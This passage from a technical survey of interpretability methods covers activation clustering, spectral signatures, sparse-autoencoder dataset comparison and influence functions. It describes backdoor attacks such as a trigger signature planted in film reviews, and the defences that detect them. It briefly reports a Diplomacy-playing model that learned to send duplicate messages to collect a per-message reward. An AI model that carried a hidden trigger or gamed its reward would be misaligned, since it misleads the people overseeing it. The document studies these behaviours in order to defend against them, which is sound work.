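On handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned, the split assigned 99.97% of the examples correctly, and the results were nearly identical at 15% and 33%. Clustering the raw pixels assigned only 58.6% correctly at the 10% level. The split was perfect for road signs with 15% or 33% poison, and for film reviews with 10%. In the reviews, the attacker added the signature "travelerthehorse" as a trigger at the end of positive reviews and labelled them negative. The smaller cluster held 479 reviews whose most typical words included the signature, "good" and "fun", so a reader could recognise the problem at once.

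Because k-means also splits a clean class in two, the method depends on the last step, which checks whether a cluster is poisoned. The most reliable test was to retrain the network without the suspect cluster and then use the new network to classify the removed examples. Genuine examples mostly got their training label again, while poisoned ones mostly got the label of the class they came from. Chen and colleagues divided the number of removed examples that got their training label by the number that got the most common other label. This ratio was at most 0.13 for the poisoned classes and at least 3.5 for the clean ones.

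A test that needs less computation uses the *silhouette score*, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is close to 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and close to 0 for overlapping ones. Clean classes scored up to 0.11 and some poisoned classes scored only 0.09 or 0.10, so this test can miss poison even when k-means has separated it almost perfectly.

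Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the poison without forming clusters. Suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of a class is poisoned and that the poison shifts the activations by a distance $\Delta$ in some direction. Put the mean of the clean examples at 0 and that of the poisoned ones at $\Delta$, and let each group have variance $\sigma^2$ around its own mean. The mean of the whole class is then $\varepsilon\Delta$, which is $\varepsilon\Delta$ from the clean mean and $(1-\varepsilon)\Delta$ from the poisoned one. The variance of the class in this direction is

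$$\sigma^2 + (1-\varepsilon)(\varepsilon\Delta)^2 + \varepsilon\bigl((1-\varepsilon)\Delta\bigr)^2 = \sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2 .$$

With $\varepsilon$ = 5% and $\Delta = 5\sigma$, the poison adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 25 ≈ 1.2 times the background variance. This more than doubles the total, an increase that is easy to see unless the clean examples vary much more in another direction. With 1% poison, the same shift adds only a quarter of the background variance, but 1% may be enough for an attacker. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models of code, attacks that poisoned 1% of the data worked every time.

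The algorithm finds the direction in which a class's activations vary most, scores each example by its squared distance from the mean in that direction, and removes the examples with the highest scores. Tran and colleagues prove that this removes nearly all the poisoned examples if $\Delta^2 \ge 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$. This demanding condition requires a shift of about 11 standard deviations at 5% poison and 24 at 1%, but the method can work without meeting it.

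They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images per class. They gave one class 250 or 500 extra, mislabelled images, each with a small mark such as a single coloured pixel. Across the eight attacks in their main results, the algorithm removed all 250 poisoned images in four cases and missed 57 in the worst case. With 500 poisoned images, it missed at most seven. Networks retrained on the remaining images misclassified marked images about as rarely as a network trained without any poisoned images. As in Chen and colleagues' experiments, raw pixels were not enough to identify the poisoned images.

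The algorithm doesn't establish whether a class contains poisoned examples. The user supplies an upper limit on their number, and the algorithm removes one and a half times that many examples from every class, including classes with no poisoned examples. The activations of poisoned and clean examples can also overlap when the trigger is subtle, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021).

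### Linking clusters across layers

Activation clustering uses a single layer, so it can't show where in the network two groups of inputs separate or merge. *Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) applies k-means to several layers separately and describes each input by the cluster it falls into at each layer. An image nearest to centre 2 in one layer, centre 5 in the next and centre 1 in the one after that has the path 2→5→1. Images with the same path form a cohort, and the researchers hypothesise that the network processes them through the same intermediate concepts.

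They first tested this on a network with a known shortcut. They trained it to tell cats from dogs, and in 90% of cases pasted a red patch on the cats and a blue patch on the dogs. The network classified 96.5% of such pictures correctly but only 54% when the patch colours were random. With two clusters in each of three layers and three in the last, almost all of 10,000 pictures followed one of three paths:

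| Path | Pictures | Animals | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 4,526 dogs, 52 cats | almost all blue |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 cats, 41 dogs | almost all red |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 431 dogs, 416 cats | mixed colours |

Kroeger and Bindschaedler also report each path's *purity*, the share of its pictures that belong to its most common class. The average purity was 0.96 on normal pictures and 0.54 with random colours. These figures add little, since they nearly match the network's accuracies. The patch colours are better evidence, because they show that the cohorts with a clear majority of cats or dogs are really cohorts of red and blue patches. An analyst who didn't know about the patches would probably notice them in a sample of each cohort, though a less visible shortcut would be harder to spot.

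A second test measured how much of a network's behaviour the paths capture. The researchers trained a simple model to predict a hair-colour classifier's answers from the paths alone. With five clusters in the last layer, it matched 71% of the answers using only that layer and 81% using the whole path. Ten clusters raised the figure to 88% and fifteen to about 90%, where it levelled off. The paths therefore lose some information that affects the answers, and adding clusters quickly increases the number of possible paths.

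The number of paths becomes a problem in large networks. For a vision transformer trained on about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, Kroeger and Bindschaedler clustered the activations of only four layers and still found 28,712 different paths. The 1,000 most common covered 47% of the photographs, so a person who had studied all 1,000 would still not have studied the paths of the other 53%.

A rare path can be a sign that an input is unfamiliar. To detect such inputs, the researchers reduce each layer's activation to six statistics, such as its maximum and variance, and cluster those with a mixture of Gaussian distributions instead of k-means. If an input fits its cluster unusually badly in some layer, the detector records −1 for that layer in the path. It flags the input if too few training examples followed the same path.

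They tested the detector on networks for faces, house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs, using seven sets of unfamiliar images for each. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. The path detector averaged 0.97 for each network, while the best of three established methods scored 0.94, 0.96 and 0.79. When the path detector accepted 95% of the familiar images, it missed 6% to 7% of the unfamiliar ones.

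The test was fairly easy, since the unfamiliar images included random noise, as well as house numbers shown to a network for faces. One of the seven sets also came from the collection the researchers had used to choose the number of clusters. More importantly for monitoring, an unfamiliar input isn't necessarily harmful, and a model can give a harmful answer to an input that follows a common path.

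### Clusters that follow wording or length

Clusters of activations in language models are easy to find and often easy to name. According to *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), researchers had sorted BERT's activations into 1,000 clusters and labelled 183 of them by 2022. In *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026), k-means on the last-token activations of Google's Gemma 2 grouped instructions by recognisable features. But a recognisable cluster may reflect a text's topic or wording and reveal little about what the model does with the text.

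Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that clusters of raw activations mostly followed individual words. As GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, worked through mathematics problems, its activations jumped between clusters at seemingly arbitrary points. In a smaller model, the activations for the word "and" clustered together whether the surrounding text described a football match or a library. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the internal components that a model uses. Prompts that all posed the same task clustered by template, and the kind of template that mattered differed between models.

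To capture more than the wording, Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained a small network to compress the activations so far into 128 numbers that would predict the next 128. Clusters of these compressed states lasted for several words and matched recognisable phases such as restating the problem or checking a result. When the researchers pushed the model's activations towards a cluster they associated with resolving ambiguity, the model showed the expected behaviour on 30 of 33 prompts, which is much stronger evidence for their interpretation than a plausible name.

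Even so, the compressed states only weakly predicted sycophancy, or whether the model would give in to a user who was wrong. Prediction improved greatly when the researchers added examples labelled for sycophancy to the training. An unsupervised method finds whatever varies most in the activations, and the behaviour a developer worries about may account for very little of that variation. *FailureScope* (2026) addresses this problem differently for task failures. It groups tasks mainly by which models fail at them, which proved more informative than the text of the tasks.

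Length can mislead in the same way. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used activations to predict how settled GPT-OSS-20B was on its next move in a simple grid game. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the truth, but predictions from length alone reached 0.64. So when the researchers clustered the sentences of the model's reasoning, they compared those where it settled on a move with others at similar positions in the same decisions. One cluster contained 14.0% of the sentences where the model settled on a move and 5.9% of the comparison sentences, so position in the text cannot explain the whole difference.

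### Layers, cluster counts and maps

The agreement that Coskun and colleagues measured in Qwen3-8B rose from 16% to 88% between one layer and the next. An analyst who had picked the earlier layer would have concluded that the model did not group questions by answer. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes a similarly abrupt change in three model families, where the clusters reflected where in the prompt the researchers had artificially inserted a concept.

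The layer with the clearest clusters seems to matter for a model's answers. Coskun and colleagues removed the ten directions of greatest variance from the activations there, which destroyed the clusters and cut accuracy by up to 40%. Doing the same in the three preceding layers made little difference. Qwen3-8B, however, re-formed the clusters in later layers and lost little accuracy.

The number of clusters is harder to justify. Chen and colleagues tried a standard statistical test for whether a class contained one cluster or two, with little success. Kroeger and Bindschaedler choose the smallest number of clusters beyond which adding more doesn't noticeably improve how well the paths predict the network's answers. This at least ties the choice to behaviour, but k-means can still merge a very small group into a larger one.

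Two-dimensional maps can make overlapping groups of activations look more separate than they are, because squeezing thousands of dimensions into two distorts distances. For example, four clusters can be equally far from one another in three or more dimensions, but at most three can be in a plane. Carter and colleagues warn that UMAP and the similar algorithm t-SNE can give different maps of the same activations, that the settings can change the result a lot, and that averaging activations over a badly chosen grid can hide important features.

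Coskun and colleagues' t-SNE maps show distinct clusters for the different answers. For another set of questions, they computed silhouette scores on the full activations and got only 0.07 to 0.27 across the five models, so the groups overlapped considerably. Maps are useful for choosing which inputs to read, but analysts should measure cluster separation in the original space.

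## Finding shared concepts and comparing populations by them

Concept methods start with a direction in activation space that tracks a property people can recognise, such as stripes in a photograph or an apology in a reply, and then find the inputs with that property. Counting those inputs describes a population, and comparing the counts for two populations shows how they differ. Clustering works in the opposite order, because the analyst groups the activations first and then has to work out what the inputs in each cluster share.

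### From supplied concepts to discovered ones

TCAV, which Kim and colleagues published in 2018, tests a concept that the analyst supplies. To find out whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, the analyst collects pictures of striped objects and a set of random pictures, and records the network's activations for both. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary, $v$, stands for "striped". The analyst then takes a set $X$ of zebra pictures and measures how the zebra score $s$ responds when the activation $h(x)$ moves slightly in that direction. The TCAV score is the share of pictures for which $s$ rises:

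$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{1}{|X|}\,\bigl|\{x \in X : \nabla s(h(x)) \cdot v > 0\}\bigr| .$$

A score of 0.9 would mean that a small push towards "striped" raises the zebra score for nine in ten pictures. A tiny rise counts as much as a large one, and the method can only test concepts that somebody has thought of.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes ACE as an extension of TCAV that does not need predefined concepts. ACE cuts the images of a class into segments, clusters the segments by their activations, and uses TCAV to score each cluster as a candidate concept. CRAFT (2023) instead approximates the activations of image patches as sums of a few non-negative directions, so one patch can contain several concepts.

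In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) point out that TCAV measures sensitivity to a concept but doesn't show whether the concept is necessary or sufficient for the output. To test for both, they erase concepts from a classifier's activations and look for the smallest sets that preserve its answer when all other concepts are erased, and the smallest sets whose removal changes it. For some ship photographs, keeping only "harbour" preserved the answer.

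Canizales and colleagues worked with lists of 150 to 300 concepts. A sparse autoencoder provides tens of thousands, and nobody has to think of them beforehand.

### Turning a document into a list of concepts

Jiang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare collections of text. The model that read the texts was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The interpretability company Goodfire had trained the autoencoder on that model's layer-50 activations from a large set of chatbot conversations. Of the autoencoder's 65,536 latents, 61,521 had labels. The others may be missing because Goodfire removed many latents related to harmful content, which is a drawback for safety work.

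The vector for a document records each latent's highest activation on any token. If a 500-word reply apologises in only three words, the maximum still captures the apology, whereas an average would almost erase it. To count the documents that have a concept, Jiang and colleagues reduce each entry to a yes or no, and a document has the concept if the latent is active on at least one token.

Taking the maximum gives longer documents more chances to activate a latent by mistake. If a latent fires wrongly on one token in 100,000, it will mark about 0.2% of 200-token documents but 2% of 2,000-token documents. When one model writes longer replies than another, part of the measured difference can come from length.

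Latents can capture how a text is written as well as what it is about. When Jiang and colleagues searched for text from a model stuck in a repetitive loop, the search using latents found a document that kept repeating a French phrase, while the search using an ordinary embedding found one that discussed loops.

An analyst can also cluster inputs using only the latents relevant to a question. With ordinary embeddings, 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems clustered by subject, such as money or time. Jiang and colleagues kept only the 500 latents whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning", and the solutions then clustered by style, such as a "first, then" sequence or a chain of "so" and "since". These clusters were less distinct. A language model given only the cluster descriptions assigned 55% to 75% of the solutions to the right cluster, compared with over 90% for the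 two best subject clusters.

### Comparing datasets by latent frequency

Let $f_i(A)$ be the share of documents in dataset $A$ that activate latent $i$. To find what distinguishes a target dataset $A$ from others $B_1, \dots, B_m$, Jiang and colleagues compute

$$\Delta_i = f_i(A) - \max_j f_i(B_j)$$

for every latent. If 30% of one model's replies contain an apology, and the most apologetic of the other models apologises in 12%, the difference is 18 percentage points. The full procedure has five steps:

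1. Run the reader model on every document and record which latents are active.
2. Keep up to 200 latents with the largest differences, as long as they exceed three percentage points.
3. Have a language model write a new label for each.
4. Have a language model merge overlapping labels into at most ten hypotheses.
5. Have a grader, a language model prompted to decide whether a text shows a given property, check every document for each hypothesis, and compute the differences again from its answers.

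Jiang and colleagues first tried the comparison on datasets with known differences. They compared descriptions of films in one genre with descriptions of films in other genres, and chatbot replies with versions that GPT-4o had rewritten in 13 different tones. GPT-5 scored how closely the top five latents matched the true difference, giving 1 for the same meaning and 0.5 for a related one. The latents averaged 0.75 for the films and 0.80 for the tones. GPT-5 scored 0.90 and 0.78 when the researchers gave it the two datasets and asked for the main difference, so an analyst doesn't need an autoencoder to find differences this plain.

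The next test had no known answers. The researchers gave 1,000 chat prompts to ten leading models of 2025 and looked for habits that set one model apart from the other nine. The largest differences that the grader confirmed included these:

| Model | Habit | Lead over the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Opens with an eager "Of course!" or similar | 51 points |
| Grok-4 | Offers further help | 46 points |
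| Grok-4 | Asks for details to clarify what the user wants | 46 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Presents information in a table | 38 points |

In one example, a riddle described eggs in a carton and then asked how many had left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle had not mentioned a basket, answered the question under several possible readings and invited the user to clarify.

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues had a language model list the differences between replies to the same prompt, then either summarised or clustered the lists. The hypotheses from latents showed larger differences on average, and the grader confirmed more of them when many models were compared. But the clustering version also found Grok-4's offers of help (a lead of 46 points) and GPT-OSS-120B's tables (a lead of 35). When only two datasets were compared, the language-model methods captured what was distinctive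 about as well as the latents did.

The latents have a clearer advantage in the number of tokens they use. Comparing ten models took 3.5 million tokens with the latents, and 25.3 and 27.5 million with the two alternatives. In the smaller comparisons, the latents used roughly half as many tokens. The researchers can also reuse a document's latents in every later comparison, whereas the alternatives require processing the replies again each time. These figures count tokens rather than money, and they exclude training the autoencoder.

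The choice of comparison also affects what a difference means. On 2,000 programming tasks, telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated raised the share of answers with a structured, step-by-step analysis by 22 points, compared with saying nothing about how it was being used. Telling it that it was deployed in production raised a very similar property by 18 points, so most of the change probably came from having any such message, rather than from the mention of evaluation.

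Kerrigan and colleagues use latents to find where a classifier makes mistakes. They trained an autoencoder with 6,144 latents on the activations of a model that sorts news articles by topic. For each latent, they tabulated the model's answers against the correct ones on the articles that activate it. A user can then rank the latents by, for example, how often the model mistakes a technology article for a business one. Because these latents come from the classifier itself, they come closer to describing its computation than latents from a separate reader do. The ranking can favour rare latents, though. A latent active in five articles, three of them misclassified, ranks above one active in 500 articles, 250 of them misclassified.

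### How many documents a comparison needs

Testing 65,536 latents at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 3,300 false alarms even if both datasets came from the same source. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.00000076. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between frequencies $p_1$ and $p_2$, an analyst then needs about

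$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

documents in each dataset. Here $z_{\alpha/2} \approx 4.95$ comes from the corrected threshold and $z_\beta \approx 0.84$ from the 80%.

For a property that occurs in 20% of one dataset and 10% of the other, $n$ is about 840. For 0.10% and 0.05%, it is

$$n \approx \frac{5.79^2 \times 0.0015}{0.0005^2} \approx 200{,}000,$$

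although the ratio between the two frequencies is the same. In datasets of that size, the property appears in about 200 documents and 100 documents.

Even without the correction, testing a single latent chosen in advance would take about 47,000 documents, because the property is so rare. The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when many latents respond to similar text, and an analyst who can tolerate some false positives could use a less strict one.

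By this standard, Grok-4's lead of 46 points on 1,000 prompts is far too large to be chance. The smallest differences that Jiang and colleagues report are less certain, because they accept a hypothesis if the grader finds a difference above one point. With 1,000 independent replies from each of two models and frequencies of 5% and 6%, the standard error of the difference is also about one point. The grader also checked the hypotheses against the same replies that had suggested them, which can reveal a wrong label but not a difference that arose by chance in that sample. Checking the hypotheses on a new set of prompts could reveal such a difference.

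### Concepts that occur together

Latents can also show which properties tend to appear in the same document. Jiang and colleagues measure this with normalised pointwise mutual information. If $P(i)$ is the share of documents that activate latent $i$, and $P(i,j)$ the share that activate both $i$ and $j$, then

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log\dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\log P(i,j)} .$$

NPMI is 0 if the latents are independent, 1 if they always occur together and −1 if they never do. For example, if two latents each occur in 1% of documents, they would occur together in 0.01% by chance. If they occur together in 0.5%, the numerator is log 50 ≈ 3.9, the denominator is −log 0.005 ≈ 5.3, and the NPMI is 0.74.

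Most pairs with a high NPMI are uninteresting, such as "dog" and "pet". Jiang and colleagues therefore keep only the pairs whose labels have very different meanings. In a collection of internet comments, some of the remaining pairs linked latents for offensive language with latents for race, gender and religion.

The method was tested on ordinary text with planted correlations. Some of the planted texts were in Croatian and full of emojis, some explained baseball rules in slang, and some gave conservative economic opinions in an academic style. The method recovered the correlations from a collection of 1,000 texts, only ten of which were planted, and also from a collection of 10,000.

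A language model that read the larger collection in ten batches did not detect the planted correlations reliably. When 1% of the texts were planted, it detected the baseball slang in all ten batches but the Croatian emojis in only one. At 0.2%, it detected only one of the four correlations the researchers were checking for, and only in one batch. This comparison somewhat favours the latents, because their counts covered all 10,000 texts at once, while each batch held only about two planted texts at the lower rate. The researchers also used keywords to pick out the planted correlations among the high-scoring pairs, whereas someone who didn't know what to look for would have had to read through them.

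There can be many high-scoring pairs to read, because 65,536 latents form over two billion pairs and NPMI gives high scores to rare coincidences. Suppose 1,000 latents are each active in one randomly chosen document out of 1,000. About 500 pairs will share a document by chance, and each will get the maximum score of 1. Requiring a minimum number of shared documents removes most of these pairs.

The most useful result concerns Tulu 3, an open language model trained from Llama 3.1 8B. Jiang and colleagues took 10,000 examples from its training data and looked for correlations between latents in the prompts and latents in the responses. Latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts correlated with a latent for "hope" in the responses. The researchers read the examples and found mathematics answers that ended with "I hope it is correct". The phrase came from a formatting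 instruction to the model that had generated the data. The language-model alternative missed this correlation.

They then checked whether Tulu 3 had learned the habit by writing new prompts that varied five features of the original ones. Tulu 3 did use the phrase, especially when a problem had several parts and involved a character. It also used the phrase to some extent when the problem was about programming. Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B never used it. The new prompts are much better evidence than the correlation because they show which features of a prompt bring out the phrase.

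### Comparing early and late training

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used latents to follow how a model changed during training. The model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, was learning to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and often break them. The researchers collected 6,400 game records, half from a training run in which the model improved and half from one in which it did not. Their main analysis used 900 records from the successful run, each about 50,000 tokens long.

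The reader model was a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, whose autoencoder has about 262,000 latents. Yan and colleagues looked for latents whose activity in the player's own messages rose or fell over the 25 training steps. A language model labelled these latents, discarded the ones it rated uninteresting and grouped the rest by meaning. For comparison, language models in another pipeline summarised each game and then each training step, and proposed hypotheses from the summaries.

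To test a hypothesis, the researchers showed graders two 250-token passages, one from the first five training steps and one from the last five, and asked which came later. The hypothesis passed if knowing it made the graders significantly more accurate. Separately, three experts judged whether each hypothesis was helpful, without knowing its source.

| Source of the hypothesis | Passed the test | Rated helpful by experts |
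|---|---|---|
| Groups of latents | 26 of 29 | 85% |
| Single latents | 9 of 20 | 63% |
| Summaries | 3 of 14 | 90% |

The experts liked the hypotheses from summaries best, but few of those hypotheses passed. One that failed was that the model increasingly proposed pacts while secretly planning to attack the same players. This would be important if true, but a passage of 250 tokens is probably too short to show it. The hypotheses that passed concerned things visible in a few sentences. For example, late in training the model more often spoke as Napoleon, with royal titles, and divided the map into "your area" and "my area".

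The test was also easier for latents to pass than the table indicates. For each hypothesis, the researchers took one passage from the stage of training where the hypothesis predicted more of the behaviour, and chose that passage because it showed the behaviour. A grader could therefore answer correctly by recognising the behaviour, even if it hadn't become more common. When Yan and colleagues drew both passages at random, the average gain in accuracy from latents fell only from 8 to 7 points. This suggests that choosing the passage had little effect on the average, but some of the 26 that passed could still have depended on it.

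People used the hypotheses less successfully than the graders did. Yan and colleagues gave 32 volunteers the same task with 18 hypotheses. Knowing that the model divided the map into spheres raised their accuracy by 52 points, and knowing about the imperial role-play raised it by 35. But knowing that the model switched into foreign languages lowered it by 28 points, because several pairs of passages contained no foreign language. The only hypothesis from the summaries that helped was that the model turned increasingly against Germany. The figures for individual hypotheses are rough, because each got only about 15 of the 277 responses, but they show that a true statement about a population can mislead someone who applies it to a short sample.

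Some findings were useful to the developers. The training procedure gave the model a small reward for each message it sent, and one latent showed that it had learned to send duplicates. The researchers then noticed duplicate entries in its private diary, which was not rewarded. A keyword search confirmed both behaviours. In the failed run, a latent for correctly ending a phase of the game stayed flat, while in the successful run it changed sharply at step 6, three steps before the rewards diverged. This is a promising early warning, although it comes from a single pair of runs.

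Yan and colleagues also included ten of the hypotheses as advice in an untrained model's instructions. The model's average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report a p-value of 0.006, but that value is consistent with 20 games per condition, and they describe only ten. With ten games per condition, the same averages and spreads give a p-value of about 0.06, so the evidence for an improvement is suggestive at best.

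### Whether the labels hold across a population

All these counts depend on labels that a language model writes from a few examples. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a BERT neuron's examples can show a clear pattern in one dataset and a different pattern in another. Jiang and colleagues have some evidence of the same problem with latents. Their searches by latent worked better on chatbot text, which resembled the autoencoder's training data, than on other text. When they rewrote the labels using examples from two text collections, searches improved in datasets similar to those collections. An analyst should therefore relabel the important latents with examples from the population under study, as Jiang and colleagues did before comparing models.

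An explanation can also cover much of one group but little of a wider population, so a claim about coverage is hard to interpret without knowing which population it refers to. Canizales and colleagues explained groups of images that a classifier treated alike, such as all the trucks it recognised. They found hundreds or thousands of explanations, but in most groups ten or fewer were enough to cover every image, leaving out those that their method couldn't explain even with every concept available. When they mixed several groups, each explanation covered a much smaller share. They take this as a sign that the explanations are specific to their groups. But part of the drop occurs because each group makes up only a fraction of the mixture. An explanation that fits 60% of ship images may fit only 6% of a collection in which one image in ten shows a ship.

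Some labels are wrong. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three interpretability researchers examined labels for an autoencoder with 16,384 latents, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B. Each researcher judged about 90 latents by hand, and a classifier extended the judgements to the rest. By this estimate, 45% to 51% of the latents had good labels. Most of the others were noisy, meaning that the texts that activated them had nothing clear in common. The estimate is rough, because the classifier's judgements agreed poorly with a more careful reference set.

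More worryingly, automatic scores missed many of the bad latents. These scores usually measure whether a language model can use a latent's label to tell text that activates the latent from other text. In the reference set, a rule based on these scores classified 58% of the noisy latents as well-explained.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) explains why rare latents are especially hard to check. Suppose a latent is active on one token in 10,000, sometimes for Socrates and sometimes for Los Angeles, and its label mentions only Socrates. A random validation sample may contain neither. The label then correctly predicts that the latent is inactive throughout the sample and gets a perfect score.

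Their own test avoids this by taking texts with low, medium and high activation and having a language model rank them using only the label. Across more than 600 autoencoders, the ranking was exactly right 64.1% of the time for most latents and 61.8% for the quarter that contributed most to the total activation. Guessing would be right 17% of the time, so the labels are informative, but they are slightly worse for the latents that most affect an analysis.

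Even a latent with a good label may not be active on every instance of its concept. Kim and colleagues studied an autoencoder in which one latent was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own latent. In another autoencoder, Zhang and Wang found two latents that had similar effects on the model's output but were active in different contexts, one on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose".

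Splitting a concept across several latents can hide a difference between datasets. Suppose a concept appears in 8% of the documents in one dataset and 12% in another, and four latents each fire on a separate quarter of those documents. Each latent's frequency then rises only from 2% to 3%, which is below the three-point cut-off that Jiang and colleagues use. Grouping the latents by meaning before counting would show the full four-point difference.

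The latents can also vary with the amount of data used to train the autoencoder. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on activations from Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one common design, the share of latents that closely matched one in the reference was 2% after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. At 50 million tokens, the autoencoders reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the latents are the same.

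Weaker matches can have unrelated labels. In an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens, one latent was labelled as being about medical topics, while its nearest counterpart in the reference was labelled as being about mathematical expressions and code. Two analysts who compare the same datasets with different autoencoders could therefore report different lists of concepts. A difference that appears with both autoencoders is more trustworthy, particularly if a grader confirms it on new documents.

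Counting single neurons would remove this source of disagreement, because everyone who uses the same reader model has the same neurons. Studies published in November 2026 by Shone and Dunlap and by Tigges and colleagues suggest that this may work, though Zhang and Wang hold the standard view that neurons mix too many unrelated features.

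## Tracing a behaviour to groups of training examples

Counting concepts can suggest where a model learned a habit, as with Tulu 3's "I hope it is correct", but it doesn't show what the model would have done without particular training examples. *Training-data attribution* estimates this. For a population of inputs, it aims to identify which part of the training data causes the model's average behaviour across them.

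### The effect of removing a group

Suppose a developer suspects that the chat model in the painkiller example learned its dangerous answers from a collection of forum posts by nurses. The developer can test this directly by retraining the model without the posts and measuring the failure rate on the same conversations. If the rate falls from 1.2% to 0.7%, the effect of removing the posts is −0.5 percentage points.

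More generally, let $S$ be the training set, $G$ a group of examples in it, and $\hat\theta(S)$ the parameters that training on $S$ produces. Let $f(x;\theta)$ measure the behaviour on input $x$, and let $F(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f(x_j;\theta)$ be its average over $m$ test inputs. The true effect of removing $G$ is

$$\Delta(G) = F\bigl(\hat\theta(S \setminus G)\bigr) - F\bigl(\hat\theta(S)\bigr).$$

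Training usually involves some randomness, such as the order of the examples, so a fair comparison averages several runs with the group and several without it. Retraining a large model for every group that might matter takes too much compute, so most methods try to predict $\Delta(G)$.

### Influence functions

An *influence function* predicts the effect by calculating what would happen if each example in the group counted very slightly less, and extrapolating to removing it altogether. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the training loss on example $z$, then

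$$\Delta(G) \approx \sum_{z \in G} \nabla F(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z;\hat\theta).$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell(z;\hat\theta)$ is the direction in which the loss on $z$ rises fastest, and removing $z$ from training moves the parameters roughly that way. The Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives of the total training loss, which measure how steeply that loss rises as the parameters move. Multiplying the gradient by $H^{-1}$ therefore gives an estimate of the parameter change, and taking the dot product with $\nabla F(\hat\theta)$ converts that estimate into a change in average behaviour.

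Because $\nabla F$ is the mean of the gradients for the individual test inputs, the formula sums effects over training examples and averages them over test inputs. An analyst can compute $H^{-1}\nabla F$ once and reuse it for every training example and every group.

A very small model shows where the formula goes wrong. Suppose the model is a single number, fitted by least squares to two 10s and eight 0s. The fitted number is the mean, 2. With a loss of $\tfrac12(\theta - y)^2$, each 10 has a gradient of 2 − 10 = −8, and $H$ is 10 because each value contributes 1. The formula predicts that removing one 10 changes the model by −0.8 and removing both changes it by −1.6. The true change from removing both is −2. The prediction is too small because $H$ still counts all ten values, although only eight remain. Dividing by 8 instead would give exactly −2, but in a real model this correction would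 require a new matrix for every group.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested the formula on groups large enough that its estimates could be inaccurate. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets, including hospital readmissions and spam. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups containing 0.25% to 25% of the examples, many of them made up of similar examples, and retrained without each group. The predicted and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, so the formula ranked the groups very well, but its estimates of the size of the effects were often far off. As in the small example, it usually underestimated the effect, except for groups whose removal was predicted to lower the loss on a test input.

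Those tests mostly concerned one test input at a time. Koh and colleagues also looked at the average loss over a whole test set, using a collection of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers. Each group contained all the examples from one crowdworker, and the rank correlations were 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of the text. The number of examples a crowdworker wrote did not predict their influence. Some crowdworkers' examples improved the model on one genre and made it worse on another, so a group's influence depends on the population of test inputs.

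Koh and colleagues also constructed artificial data for which the formula gets the direction of the effect wrong, and they could not fully explain why it worked so much better on real data. Logistic regression is also a much easier case than neural networks, since its loss has a single minimum.

### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, avoid the calculus and learn the effects from a very large number of training runs. For CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs, they used the following procedure:

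1. Pick a random half of the 50,000 training images.
2. Train a new network on that half and record its margin on each test image, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class.
3. Repeat this 300,000 times.
4. For each test image $x$, fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from the list of training images that were present, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.

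Each training image $z$ gets a weight $w_x(z)$. The predicted margin after training on a subset $S'$ is a constant plus the sum of $w_x(z)$ over $S'$, so removing a group should lower the margin by the sum of its weights. To explain a cohort of test images, an analyst can average each training image's weight over the cohort, then add up the averages.

Training one network took 17 seconds, and a machine with eight GPUs could train about 40,000 a day, so training all 300,000 would take about a week. On new random halves, the predicted and actual margins had a correlation above 0.99. The harder test was to remove between 10 and 1,280 chosen images from the full training set, such as those most similar to the test image. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was still 0.96, and 0.90 for a collection of satellite images.

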